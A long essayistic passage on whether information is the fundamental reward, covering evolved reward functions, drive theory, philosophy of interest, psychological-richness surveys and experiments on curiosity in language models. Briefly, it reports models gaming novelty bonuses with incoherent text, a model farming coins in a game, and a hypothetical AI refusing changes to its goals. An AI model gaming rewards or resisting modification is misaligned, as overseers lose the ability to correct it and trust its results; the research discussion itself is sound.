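In one world, the creature could get food by opening boxes, but no food appeared until halfway through its life. Fitness depended only on eating. A creature rewarded only for eating would have had no reason to touch the boxes early on. The best reward function also rewarded it for opening them, so it spent its early life doing what would have looked like play and had mastered the skill by the time the food arrived.

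In another world, fitness depended only on satisfying hunger, but the creature could not eat while thirsty. The best reward function there also took thirst into account. A reward for play and a reward connected with water can therefore arise in the same way, and neither has to come from the other.

The box-opening creature had a specific taste for opening boxes rather than a general curiosity. This taste served it well because boxes would later contain food. A broader reward for learning might do better in a world where useful things kept changing, but these simulations don't show that one would evolve.

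Singh and colleagues chose the winning reward functions themselves. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) describes a more natural simulation, in which agents passed slightly altered reward functions to their offspring and died of hunger or old age. Rewards for food evolved from random starting points. Rewards for movement became either slightly negative or strongly positive, although too much activity made the agents less efficient at finding food.

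In 2011 Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed a model of how bodily rewards might work within a single life. The body has a set point for water, temperature and so on, and its drive grows as it moves away from them. The reward is the reduction in drive:

reward = drive before − drive after

Suppose drive is the square of the shortfall. An animal that is 6 units short of water and drinks 2 units gets a reward of 36 − 16 = 20. If it is only 2 units short, the same drink gives a reward of 4. The model explains why water is more rewarding to a thirstier animal. Like the old drive theory, which it resembles, it had trouble explaining the results from the dogs fed by vein. In a later version, Keramati and Gutkin therefore proposed that the brain uses taste to estimate how much a food will reduce the shortfall.

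This equation has the same form as learning progress, since both subtract a new gap from an old one. Van de Cruys uses the resemblance to treat drives as prediction errors. But the two equations measure different kinds of gap. Telling a thirsty animal exactly how dehydrated it is would give it information without reducing its thirst.

### A river or a brick wall

The disagreement is easier to judge on a specific question, such as why people like looking at some views more than others. In an online debate on that question, one participant argued that the value of information explains almost everything people choose to look at and listen to, including art, music and trivia. The other argued that the brain also has many simple inborn detectors, each contributing its own reward.

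The second participant pointed out that most people would rather look out on a river than on a brick wall, even after years of the same view. The first replied that a river keeps changing with the light and weather, and suggests places to explore. Paintings are a better test because they don't change. When the second participant's family moved house, they hung the same pictures again, although they owned a pile of others they had never hung. The first answered that people hang pictures partly for their guests, and that landscapes are only a small share of the art people like.

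These examples don't settle much, because a preference for a view can have many causes. The argument from camouflage is stronger. A young animal that stands against the wrong background may be eaten, so it can't learn by trial and error which background is right and needs an inborn preference. The same goes for prey that flee the smell of a predator they have never met. A reward for information is little use when an animal has to respond correctly the first time.

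Human babies are a harder case. The second participant expected them to pay more attention to speech than to equally familiar birdsong. A newborn has no way to know that speech will be more useful, so this preference would suggest an inborn bias. There may be a similar bias towards faces. One theory is that the superior colliculus, a region of the midbrain, responds to three dark blobs arranged like two eyes and a mouth.

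The first participant replied that babies don't need to know what will be useful, only to notice where they are learning fastest, and that speech has a lot of structure they can learn. On this view, a child who grew up without people would find speech only a little more interesting than birdsong. The two participants' views lead to different predictions, but neither participant had an experiment that compared speech with other sounds that were just as familiar and as easy to learn.

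The first participant eventually accepted that inborn circuits largely control what infants look at. They also accepted inborn tastes for sugar, fat and salt, a probable inborn fear of heights, and some inborn basis for sexual attraction. Their remaining claim was about how adults choose what to read, watch and hear. That claim is plausible, but the exceptions include most of the pleasures that information was supposed to explain.

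### Pain, thirst, affection and addiction

Pain is the clearest problem for the view that all reward is information. The volunteers in the coin-toss experiment had already felt each temperature of the probe, so they had little to learn from the heat, but they still avoided the hottest temperature most. Van de Cruys answers that the body can never come to expect damage, however well the person predicts it. This may be true, but then the badness of pain depends on an inborn requirement for an undamaged body.

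Steady pain is even harder for Joffily and Coricelli to explain. If free energy is high but constant, their formula gives a neutral feeling, and a constant toothache isn't neutral. Van de Cruys could say that it feels bad because the sufferer expects relief that doesn't come. But then people who had given up hope of relief should stop hurting.

Thirst is a different problem for the theory. Sun and Firestone note that a thirsty person who predicts that they are drinking can correct the error by finding water or by dropping the prediction, and that dropping it is often easier. The theory therefore works only if the prediction is very hard to drop, yet people do drop it when they are fasting or when the water is unsafe. Van de Cruys and colleagues explain this by shifts in confidence between competing expectations. The homeostatic model explains ordinary drinking more simply, by treating water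 as rewarding because the body is short of it, even if the drinker knows exactly what it will taste like.

Different theories that reduce reward to information make opposite predictions about affection. If reward comes from learning something new, a partner of forty years should be much less rewarding than a stranger, but if it comes from meeting expectations, the partner should be more rewarding. Both are sometimes true of people. But someone defending the view that affection is a form of information can explain either result by switching theories, so neither result would be evidence for that view.

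In the late 1950s, Harry Harlow gave infant monkeys two dummy mothers, one of bare wire and one covered in soft cloth. The infants spent most of their time clinging to the cloth one, even when only the wire one gave milk. The cloth mother did nothing new, so it offered them little to learn. In a strange room, the infants clung to it first and then began to explore, but without it they often froze. Their curiosity seems to have depended on comfort rather than produced it.

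Addiction fits an information theory better in one respect. Van de Cruys argues that a habit is rewarding simply because the person expects to perform it, and habits can persist after their original reward has lost its value. But a drug can be rewarding the first time, before there is any habit. People can also come to want the drug more even while liking it less, although they learn almost nothing new from the thousandth dose.

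Drugs that raise dopamine plausibly work by imitating the brain's signal for an outcome that is better than expected, so that every dose registers as good news. If so, the signal is rewarding even when the news is false, as in the patient's seizures.

Sun and Firestone describe a person who predicts that they will drink too much on an evening out, and who therefore brings less cash and asks friends to keep an eye on them. If people simply acted to make their predictions come true, the prediction should make this person drink more, and the friends, who now expect it too, should encourage them. A defender can't explain the precautions by saying that the person really predicts they will either drink too much or find a way to prevent it, because that prediction would come true whichever they did.

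## Whether interest is the pleasure people value most

Even if curiosity is not people's strongest motive, interest could be what they value most when they think it over. Philosophers have argued for something like this since Aristotle, and psychologists have recently started asking people about it directly.

### Knowing and finding out

Near the end of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argues that contemplation is the best human activity because it exercises the intellect, which he considers the highest part of a person. People can keep it up longer than any physical activity, they need little help or equipment for it, and they do it for its own sake. He adds that its pleasures are remarkably pure and lasting.

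But contemplation in Aristotle's sense means thinking about truths one already knows. He expects people who have knowledge to spend their time more pleasantly than people who are still seeking it. He observes that new things delight people at first and please them less later, because the mind works hard on them initially and then relaxes. He regards this need for change as a defect in human nature, and thinks a god would enjoy a single, simple pleasure forever. Aristotle therefore supports the view that thinking is the best pleasure, but gives little support to the view that *new* information is.

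The usual objection is that a person is more than an intellect, so the best activity for the intellect may not make the best life for the person. Aristotle partly concedes this. He says that a life of pure contemplation would be too high for a human being, and elsewhere that nobody would choose to live without friends, even if they had every other good.

### Mill's judges

John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism* (1861) proposes judging which of two pleasures is better by asking people who have experienced both. If almost all of them prefer one, and would not give it up for any amount of the other, that pleasure is of a higher kind. Mill thought they would prefer the pleasures that use their higher faculties. He wrote that no intelligent person would agree to become a fool, even one who was more satisfied with life.

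Many people who know both higher and lower pleasures choose the lower. Mill replied that they have lost the capacity for the higher kind through disuse, as happens easily. Some people do lose it, but if Mill disqualifies everyone who prefers the lower kind on that ground, his test can only favor the higher. A scholar who has never much enjoyed food or dancing may be just as poor a judge.

Mill's verdict would not establish the hypothesis even if every judge agreed with it. His higher pleasures include those of feeling, imagination and moral sentiment as well as those of the intellect, so someone who refuses to become a contented pig is refusing to lose friendship and self-respect along with curiosity. To isolate interest, the judges would have to choose between a life with interest but no affection and one with affection but no interest, a choice Mill did not give them.

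### A snake on the path

Mill counted interest among the pleasures, but in *The Interesting and the Pleasant*, the philosopher Lorraine Besser (2023) argues that it is a good separate from pleasure. On this view, an experience is interesting when it engages parts of the mind that were at rest, and its value lies in how that feels. Besser imagines two readers of the same biography of the novelist Jack Kerouac. Ingrid, who had a sheltered upbringing, finds it enthralling and plans to read all the others. Anna is so bothered that Kerouac left his daughter that she has to force herself to finish. Schmidhuber also held that interest depends on the observer, but Besser doubts that anyone could write a formula for it.

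The best evidence that interest isn't pleasure is that some experiences are both interesting and uncomfortable. For example, a walker who comes across a snake may be fascinated partly because the encounter is unnerving.

Hedonists, who believe that pleasure is the only thing good in itself for a person, have at least two replies. Ben Bramble argues that people have more kinds of pleasure than they can detect, so the walker may be enjoying the snake without realising it. Chris Heathwood defines a pleasure as an experience that someone wants for its own sake. By that definition, most experiences that people find interesting are pleasures. Besser answers that psychologists and economists use "pleasure" to mean something that feels good, and that people are more likely to pursue interest if philosophers recognise it as a separate good. These are sensible reasons to use the words this way, but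 they don't show that Bramble is wrong about the walker.

Besser's reply to another objection brings her view closer to Heathwood's. Barbara Montero pointed out that obsessive thoughts occupy the mind intensely but are not good for the person who has them. Besser replies in *Engagement, Experience, and Value* (2023) that such thoughts are mental activity but not engagement, because engagement has to be willing. This excludes obsessive thoughts, but it also makes interest, by definition, something the person welcomes, which is close to what Heathwood means by pleasure.

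Neither view supports the hypothesis that interest is the deepest pleasure. Besser holds that interest is not a pleasure, while the hedonists count it as one pleasure among many. Besser deliberately leaves open how interest ranks against pleasure. Someone choosing between an interesting evening and a pleasant one can only go by which they respond to more, and that differs from person to person.

Besser also denies that novelty is valuable in itself. Novelty is useful because it tends to engage the mind, though it terrifies some people instead. Familiar things can be interesting too, like the trees Besser habitually looks at through the window while the dentist drills. A person with Alzheimer's disease might find the same book as interesting every day as a philosopher finds a new project, but this example is less clear because a reader who has forgotten yesterday's reading may find the book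 new each time.

### One life out of three

Besser also worked with the psychologist Shigehiro Oishi, whose group has tried to measure how much people value a life of this kind. In *The Psychologically Rich Life Questionnaire*, Oishi, Choi and colleagues (2019) define a psychologically rich life as one with a variety of interesting experiences that change a person's perspective. They wrote 82 statements, cut them to 36, and kept the 17 whose answers were most closely related when 203 American students completed them. People rate their agreement with each statement, such as "My life has been full of unique, unusual experiences", from 1 to 7. The students' scores changed little over two weeks and correlated moderately with ratings from people who knew them well (0.35, compared with 0.42 for life satisfaction).

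In the questionnaire, people rate how rich their lives have been. To find out what people want, the group asked 3,728 participants in nine countries, including India, Norway and Angola, to choose their ideal life from three options.

| Ideal life | What characterises it | Share choosing it, from lowest country to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Happy | Comfort, enjoyment and stability | 49.7 to 69.9 per cent |
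| Meaningful | Fulfilment and purpose | 14.2 to 38.5 per cent |
| Psychologically rich | Varied, interesting and perspective-changing experiences | 6.7 to 16.8 per cent |

The happy life came first in every country. Even in Germany, where the psychologically rich life was most popular, only one person in six chose it, and in Singapore fewer than one in ten did. These results would be very odd if interest were what people valued most on reflection.

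The survey results don't refute the hypothesis outright, partly because of how the rich life was worded. *Individuals' Assessments of Their Own Wellbeing, Subjective Welfare, and Good Life*, a set of Swedish studies that borrowed its adjectives from Oishi's group, describes that life as "eventful, interesting, dramatic and surprising". A botanist who wants to study mosses quietly for forty years might well prefer the life described as stable and simple. Oishi and colleagues also say that interest makes a life rich only if it changes the person's perspective, so respondents weren't choosing simply between interest and pleasure. And the survey asked people regardless of which lives they had led, whereas Mill would have asked only those who had led more than one.

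More people choose interest when the question is about regret. The group asked 1,611 Americans what they regretted most, and then whether undoing it would have made their lives happier, more meaningful or psychologically richer. About 28 per cent said richer. In Korea, 35 per cent said richer, 37.4 per cent more meaningful and 27.6 per cent happier, according to Scientific American's *In Defense of the Psychologically Rich Life*. One person regretted not going to a four-year college and missing some interesting experiences there. But regrets show what people feel they have gone without, which may not be what they value most. Someone with a comfortable home and a dull job may regret the dullness and still keep the home if forced to choose between it and more interesting work.

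An Estonian study, *Psühholoogiline rikkus Eesti valimil*, fits that reading. The people who preferred a psychologically rich life were the most satisfied with their lives and reported the most positive emotion and meaning. Wanting such a life may make people happy, but it is at least as likely that people who already have comfort and purpose are free to want something else.

### The monk and the glassblower

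In *Psychological Richness*, the psychologist Todd Kashdan compares two people at the end of their lives, both at peace with how they lived. One is a monk who has spent decades in a stone room, mostly content. The other has quit good jobs to learn glassblowing and has fallen in and out of love. Kashdan has spent his career studying curiosity and hoped the idea of psychological richness would hold up, but he doesn't think anybody knows whose life went better.

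Much of Kashdan's case comes from a draft paper by other researchers. They object that advocates of richness find that some people value it, then claim that everyone would benefit from it. The glassblower's preferences don't show what is good for the monk. Kashdan adds that when Oishi's team let people describe an ideal life in their own words, they mentioned things such as family, work, money, stability and peace. Richness mostly appeared once the researchers supplied a checklist that included it. This result damages the hypothesis more than the forced choice does, because nobody had told these people that an interesting life had to be dramatic.

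The draft also reanalyses the original questionnaire data and finds four or five separate factors instead of one, with the items about novelty in one cluster and those about boredom in another. In Oishi and colleagues' sample of 1,562 American adults, the four reverse-worded items shared less than 8 per cent of their variation with the main factor. *The Psychologically Rich Life Questionnaire in China* likewise found that the last four items formed a factor of their own, which it calls "life mundaneness". Reverse-worded items often form a separate factor simply because they confuse people. But the split may be real, since a person can avoid boredom without having many new experiences, as the monk may have done for decades.

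### Three hundred years at forty-two

A lifetime may be too short to show how much novelty matters. The essayist Venkatesh Rao, in *Intelligence Reconsidered* (2017), calls curiosity "the central appetite for life itself" in creatures with large enough brains, and says a long life without interest is a curse. Few people have stated the hypothesis more strongly, but Rao's claim follows partly from his definition of the interesting as whatever is enjoyable to think about.

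In *The Makropulos Case* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams made the classic argument that any of us would become indifferent to everything if we lived long enough. His example is Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek, who takes an elixir at 42 and stays that age for 300 years. By then she is indifferent to everything, and she refuses another dose and dies.

His argument starts from what he calls categorical desires, such as the desire to finish a book or see a child grow up, which give a person a reason to stay alive. The desire for lunch does not, because it matters only if the person is going to be alive anyway. If an immortal's character stays the same, everything that could happen to someone of that character and mean something to them will eventually have happened. If the character keeps changing, the immortal may never be bored, but the person who first drank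 the elixir has little reason to look forward to a life built around someone else's desires.

Williams also doubts that an eternity of intellectual inquiry would satisfy even a person who loves inquiry now, because it might be less fulfilling if they could do nothing else.

John Martin Fischer replied in *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994) that only some pleasures run out. Climbing a mountain to prove that one can may be worth doing only once, but good meals, sex, music and prayer remain rewarding if people leave suitable gaps between them. A change of character probably isn't so bad either. Few people have the same interests at forty as they had at ten, and growing up isn't usually a misfortune.

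Fischer's reply is more convincing, and it counts against the hypothesis, because the pleasures that would keep an immortal life from becoming boring don't need to be new. Even Williams's argument supports novelty less than it seems to. Makropulos could have learned a new language every year, but she had no reason to care about learning one, and more information would not have given her one.

### The same perfect day

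Eliezer Yudkowsky, who used the encryption machine to object to Schmidhuber's goal, welcomes novelty as one value among several. In a series of essays on "fun theory" from 2008 and 2009, he asks what would make a very long future worth living. *Complex Novelty* discusses a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* who edits his own mind so that he loves carving table legs, and then carves thousands of them. Yudkowsky finds this a sad way to spend eternity, even though the carver enjoys it. Each leg is new in a trivial sense, but Yudkowsky wants novelty that teaches a person something. He suggests that people could avoid running out of it by becoming more intelligent, since a more intelligent mind can enjoy things that a simpler one can't. Williams would presumably ask whether someone who had changed in this way was still the same person.

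*Value is Fragile* (2009) imagines a civilisation that has nearly every human value but lacks boredom. Such a civilisation might work out the single best experience and replay it for ever. Yudkowsky considers this future close to worthless, so he sees novelty as necessary for a valuable one.

The same essay then describes a future in which an agent goes on making genuine discoveries but has no experiences, so nobody enjoys them. Yudkowsky thinks this future would be worthless too. His other essays add physical sensation, freedom and emotional involvement with other people to the list of what a good future needs. Being necessary doesn't make novelty more fundamental than the other values on that list, just as a rectangle needs width to have any area, but width isn't more fundamental than height. Yudkowsky's first case shows at most that a good future needs novelty, and his second shows that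 novelty is not enough.

### Always interested, and alone

If interest were enough for a good life, a researcher who made a fascinating discovery every day would have a good life even while in constant pain and with nobody to tell.

Besser would say that the discoveries are good for the researcher but that other things can outweigh them, which seems right. There may also be a limit to how bad an interesting life can be. Besser argues that real terror leaves the mind unable to engage with anything, and the infant monkeys that froze without their cloth mother suggest that fear shuts down curiosity too. Pain doesn't always prevent interest, since people in hospital can still read.

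Kashdan's critics argue that if interest and a changed perspective were all that mattered, then starvation, war or the death of a loved one would be good for people whenever they provided enough of both. Hardly anyone believes this. Ten marketing studies that Kashdan cites found that people do sometimes choose unpleasant experiences for the sake of richness, but they did so because they saw the suffering as a way to grow, which is a good beyond interest and a changed perspective.

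Oishi's group gives a more sympathetic example: Renée, the heroine of Muriel Barbery's novel *The Elegance of the Hedgehog*. She is a widow with little money and no wish to improve the world, but she has a rich inner life through books. They believe she led a good life. In an interview with the University of Chicago, Oishi said that psychological richness might help people without stable relationships or finances to see their lives as worthwhile. He may be right, but Renée also feels joy and contentment, so she is not a case of interest without pleasure. Much of the novel's plot also concerns the friends she makes late in life and how much they change it.

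Real people with rich lives are rarely miserable either. Oishi and Cha (2026), in *The Signature Emotions of a Happy Life, a Meaningful Life*, looked for the emotions that best identified a rich life in samples of 158 and 435 people. Grief was one of them in both samples, but so were delight in one and thrill and compassion in the other. A relative lack of dejection or unhappiness also identified a rich life.

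The evidence on loneliness is less clear. Konishi, Kimura and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological richness as a distinct dimension of well-being*, surveyed 11,041 people in Japan. Among people equally satisfied with their lives and equally sure that their lives had meaning, those with psychologically richer lives reported more support from friends and relatives but also scored slightly higher on a scale of social isolation. That scale was not very reliable, however, and one of its questions was whether people would like more friends than they have, to which a sociable person might well say yes. Richness also went with positive feelings, but some of that link is built in, because one of the questions used to measure those feelings was whether life is interesting.

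The pleasure of company is hard to separate from the pleasure of interest because other people are among the most interesting things in our lives. One test is whether people would accept a more interesting substitute for someone's company. People sometimes drift away from dull friends. But many also spend years visiting a parent with dementia who tells the same story every time, and they don't visit to hear something new.

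## Whether an advanced AI would be rewarded by information

An AI will find information rewarding only if its design or training makes it do so. People who expect this to happen usually argue that no mind can become capable without curiosity. Knowledge often proves useful in ways that nobody could foresee, and an animal that investigated only what it already knew to be useful would miss most of this knowledge. That is probably why animals evolved to enjoy finding things out. An AI that didn't enjoy discovery would supposedly learn too little to achieve much, so a capable AI must either start out curious or make itself curious.

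Yudkowsky and Soares accept much of this in *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, but they think it rests on a false choice between enjoying discovery and ignoring everything unknown. A mind that doesn't enjoy discovery can still estimate what a piece of information is worth and go and get it, much as someone with no interest in boilers will read the manual when the heating fails. The forum post *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* separates three things that people call curiosity: a pleasure they value for its own sake, a drive that evolution gave them, and a set of useful behaviours, such as noticing a surprise and studying it until it makes sense. A capable AI needs the behaviours but could have them without the drive or the pleasure.

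### What a scan is worth

Suppose a robot looking for valuables passes an odd patch of ground. It estimates a 1 per cent chance that treasure is buried there. The treasure would be worth $5,000 and digging costs $100, so digging straight away would lose $50 on average. Without more information, the robot should move on and earn nothing.

A scanner could tell it for certain whether the treasure is there. Ninety-nine times in a hundred, the robot would scan, find nothing and move on. Once in a hundred it would dig and make $4,900. That averages $49 per scan, so the robot should scan if doing so costs less than $49. This figure is the value of information:

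value of information = expected result with the answer − expected result without it

The robot doesn't need to feel anything about the patch. If the treasure were worth only $90, digging would never pay, and the scan would be worth nothing because no result could change what the robot did. An agent that valued information only for its effect on decisions would never give up water for early news about a gamble, as Blanchard's monkeys did, or accept pain to see the result of a coin toss.

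The robot may have no idea what could be under the patch, and so have nothing to put into the formula. A curious person would look anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the robot could still decide whether to look, because a mind can learn from experience how often investigations that seem pointless turn out to be useful. If the robot has inspected 1,000 oddities and five of them led to finds worth $2,000 each, each inspection has been worth $10 on average, so it should inspect similar oddities whenever doing so costs less than $10. It could then refine the rule for different kinds of oddity. Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that human curiosity is well tuned, since people were long satisfied with the story that Thor throws the lightning, and students often find the mathematics that explains lightning dull.

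### Levers and cheesecake

An agent that doesn't enjoy novelty still has to try new things, because it can't know which option is best until it has tried some. Decision theorists call this the trade-off between exploring and exploiting.

Suppose an agent has a machine with a very large number of levers. Each lever always pays the same amount, anything from 0 to 100 coins, but the agent has to pull it to find out how much. If the agent has 100 pulls and decides in advance how many levers to try, it does best by trying 13 and then sticking with the best of them. It can expect about 87 coins per pull, compared with 50 if it tried a new lever every time. With 10,000 pulls, it should try about 140 levers, which takes less than 2 per cent of its pulls instead of 13 per cent.

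Yudkowsky and Soares give the extreme example of a superintelligence that wants only to eat tasty cheesecake and has a billion galaxies to work with. It might spend a million years and a whole galaxy's resources trying every plausible kind of cheesecake, never eating the same one twice. Once further improvements became negligible, it would turn the other galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found and eat that forever. It would know that a human would find this boring, but it wouldn't care.

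The example assumes that the best cheesecake stays the best and that the millionth slice is worth as much as the first. If the world changed, the agent would have to keep checking its options, but only as often as the changes made it worthwhile. So an agent can explore an enormous amount without a lasting taste for novelty.

### A pill for opening car doors

Telling an AI like this how much happier it would be if it were curious might not persuade it to become curious. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that wants only to fill the universe with titanium cubes. It can correctly predict that if it changed itself to pursue happiness, it would be glad it had, but also that the universe would then contain fewer cubes, so it doesn't make the change.

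They compare curiosity to a pill that makes people feel delighted whenever they open a car door. People already open car doors without the pill, because they want to get somewhere. Someone who took it might keep opening and closing the door and never get to the shops.

This is a strong argument that an AI without curiosity would not choose to acquire it. It gives less support to another of their suggestions, that an AI that starts with a curiosity drive might well replace it with a more efficient calculation. An AI that wanted discoveries for their own sake could predict that, without this desire, it would stop making discoveries that served no other purpose. It would then refuse the change for the same reason as the cube-maker. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this, because they expect pressure towards the calculation only in AIs that don't prefer the emotional way of doing things. A lot therefore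 depends on which preferences training produces.

### Habits that become ends

Evolution selected animals for survival and reproduction, and some of them came to want information they couldn't use. Training might similarly lead an AI to want such information. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that language models may come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, and that an AI whose early training rewarded random exploration might develop its own instincts about what to investigate. They doubt that these instincts would look much like human curiosity.

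Readers of the forum post disagreed about how likely this is. One expected AIs to have curiosity drives by default. This reader argued that a superintelligence can use reasoning to decide to investigate things, but a system has to become superintelligent first, and a reward for learning helps it improve through play.

Another reader argued that animals need curiosity because of limits that artificial networks don't share. A kitten has to learn to pounce by playing because an adult cat's learning can't be copied into its brain. A robot cat could start with everything earlier robot cats had learned, and could also learn from human exploration, including a vast amount of video of people attempting foolish stunts. A fleet of robots could explore without any of them being curious. Each would act on one theory of the world until it succeeded or destroyed itself, and their shared network would learn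 from the result.

Designers may make an AI curious because curiosity is simple and it works, although the second reader is probably right that an AI could explore without it. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would learn in a brain-like way, expects designers to write a curiosity reward into such systems by hand, because he thinks training in a complex environment would otherwise fail. He thinks they could plausibly switch it off once the AI was intelligent enough to see why exploring was useful. He also thinks the AI would need a separate drive to pay attention to people, since an agent with only curiosity might spend its time on the colours of pebbles, or on endless patterns it generated in its own head.

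If Byrnes is right, an advanced AI may well be rewarded by new and interesting information, at least for a while. But it would have this reward because its designers found it useful, and they could add others.

### Paying a language model to surprise itself

Designers already add exploration rewards when they train language models. In one common method, the model writes several answers to a maths problem, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. Models often settle on a narrow range of solutions too early. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, tried to prevent this with a bonus for answers that the model itself considered improbable:

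bonus = −(1/T) × sum of log p(token) over the answer's T tokens

Tokens are words or pieces of words, and p is the probability the model gave each one when it wrote the answer. With natural logarithms, an answer whose tokens each had a probability of 90 per cent scores 0.11, and one whose tokens each had 50 per cent scores 0.69. This is the prediction-error score again, applied to the model's own writing.

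A model could earn a large bonus by writing nonsense, so Dai and colleagues capped the bonus at a fraction of the ordinary reward. For example, if a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −1, and the cap is a third, then an unusual correct answer can earn up to 1.33, while an unusual wrong answer still loses at least 0.67. Confident wrong answers lose the most because they get the smallest bonus.

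The researchers tested a small model on four sets of maths problems. Its average score was 48.2 per cent after ordinary training and 50.6 per cent when they added the bonus but switched it off partway through training. When they kept the bonus at full strength to the end, the score was again 48.2 per cent.

They had also tried counting how often each kind of answer appeared, but their method put most answers into the same few categories. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey of such methods, calls the definition of novelty for a language model an open question, and warns that a model can inflate some novelty scores with incoherent text. Other designers therefore limit the bonus. *ExTra* (2026) rewards novelty only in correct answers, and *Count Counts* (2025) scales its bonus down so that it doesn't overpower the main reward.

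A bigger bonus also doesn't always mean more learning. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine that can either reveal whether its alarm will ever ring or keep showing random digits and colours. Agents that maximise certain standard rewards for novelty or surprise choose the digits and colours.

### What remains after training

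The bonus stops when training ends, but it leaves changes in the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Those changes might give the model a wider range of solutions, a habit of exploring, or something like a desire for new information. Dai and colleagues measured how accurate, varied and confident the model's answers were, but these measurements can't distinguish these possibilities.

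A habit of exploring can outlast training. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) describes a method that trains agents across several attempts, so that what they learn in one can earn them reward in a later one. The agents did 11 to 19 per cent better than conventionally trained ones on two puzzle games and a simulated shopping task, and coped better with harder and unfamiliar tasks. This is good evidence that training can teach a general strategy of exploring. But exploring improved the agents' results on the tasks, so the finding fits Yudkowsky and Soares's account at least as well as the hypothesis.

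Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that current language-model agents aren't curious at all. Schmidhuber is one of the paper's authors. They would call an agent curious only if it does four things:

1. It predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
2. It improves those predictions as it goes along.
3. It chooses actions partly for the improvement it expects from them.
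4. It keeps what it has learned after the original observations have dropped out of its working text.

Dai's bonus fails the first requirement because it scores the model's own words, not the world. Ordinary agents observe the world when they run a command or open a web page, but Leon Engländer and others, in work cited by Amayuelas and colleagues, found that agents discover useful information in their environment and then fail to act on it.

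The fourth requirement seems too strict, because someone who will have forgotten a book by tomorrow can still be curious about it today. The third is closer to what the hypothesis needs, and researchers could test for it. They would offer an agent several actions that were about equally good for its task and see whether it preferred the most informative one. If it did, they would remove its internal reward for learning and see whether the preference disappeared.

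Amayuelas and colleagues think a few experimental systems already meet all four requirements. One, WorldLLM, keeps a list of written hypotheses about its environment and gets no external reward. It worked best when it sought out events that its hypotheses predicted badly. So people can deliberately build a curious language agent, which supports Byrnes's expectation more than the claim that curiosity comes with intelligence.

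### Six models with nothing to do

Another way to look for curiosity is to leave a model alone and see what it does. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) gave six models a memory, a way to send messages to a human operator, and no task. Each model had three runs of ten rounds.

In 7 of the 18 runs, the model set itself a project. One invented a search algorithm based on ants that leave warning scents, then looked for bugs in its own code. In 4 runs, the model experimented on itself. A Gemini model, for instance, predicted what it would do first in the next round and was wrong. In the remaining 7 runs, the model philosophised about its own nature. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 always chose projects, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 always chose philosophy.

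This looks a lot like curiosity, but the instructions told every model that it was "designed for continuous exploration" and had to choose what to explore. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how models respond to an invitation to explore than of whether they would explore without one. The models' only source of outside information was the operator, whom Claude Sonnet 4 messaged about eight times per run and o3 less than once on average. None of the models asked for more capabilities, although an agent that badly wanted new information might have asked for something to read.

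### Letters in four rooms

Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, tested whether models act on the interests they state. They repeatedly asked three Claude models what they would like to talk about, and the answers often included consciousness, understanding and creativity. Each model then explored a virtual building with four rooms of 20 letters each. The letters in one room covered the model's favourite subjects, and those in the other rooms contained coding problems, repetitive chores and hostile criticism of the model.

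Each model had ten sessions of each of three kinds. In the first kind, the model could move freely between rooms. In the second, after four letters, the favourite room cost 20 coins to enter and the hostile room cost 2. In the third, the favourite room paid 2 coins and the hostile room paid 20. The table shows the average share of letters that came from the favourite room. An even split would be 25 per cent.

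| Model | Free choice | Favourite room costs most | Favourite room pays least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26% | 27% | 19% |

When the rooms were free, the two newer models did what they had said they would like to do. Charges and payments both disrupted this, although the researchers gave the models no reason to save or earn coins. When the rooms paid, Sonnet 3.7 collected an average of 1,150 coins in ten minutes, largely by walking in and out of the hostile room. It may have valued coins more than interesting letters. Or it may have been copying what people do when a game offers points, in which case its choice of letters might be copied too.

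The experiment measures a preference for certain subjects, not for new information. A model that preferred new information might well have read a few letters in every room. Sonnet 3.7 did roughly that when it could choose freely, but a model with no preference would do the same.

The same problem affects Anthropic's published research on its Claude 4 models. Tagliabue and Dung mention two patterns from it, a "consciousness attractor" and a "spiritual bliss attractor state". An attractor is a theme that a model keeps returning to across conversations. This suggests a stable preference, but not a preference for novelty. Anthropic has also let two of its models end abusive conversations, which is relevant to what they avoid but has little to do with curiosity.

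### Potions

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing whether models keep learning when nobody requires it. It compared five models with 175 people in a game about brewing potions. On each of 144 turns, the player picked one of six potions, guessed its recipe, then found out whether the guess was right. A player who had solved one potion could brew it again for a guaranteed success or try to solve another. The game ended with a surprise test on all the potions. The people got no extra pay or course credit for learning the recipes.

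People mostly worked their way through the potions. They guessed correctly 40 per cent of the time during the game and 64 per cent in the test. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B succeeded more often than people during the game but did worse in the test, because they tended to solve an easy potion and keep brewing it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did badly throughout, though it improved when acrobatic moves replaced the potions. Unlike the other models, Gemini 2.5 Pro moved between potions much as people did and got nearly everything right in the test.

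Although capable, GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B behaved like the agent with the levers after it has stopped exploring. This counts against the idea that curiosity appears automatically as models become more capable. The evidence isn't conclusive, because GPT-5 was running with minimal reasoning, and asking the models to reason step by step narrowed the gap between game and test. All five models also date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have appeared since. But a follow-up with the newer GPT-5.4, which played the same on-screen version as the people, led to the same conclusions. Gemini's result suggests that a lot depends on how a company trains its model.

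### Imitation and enjoyment

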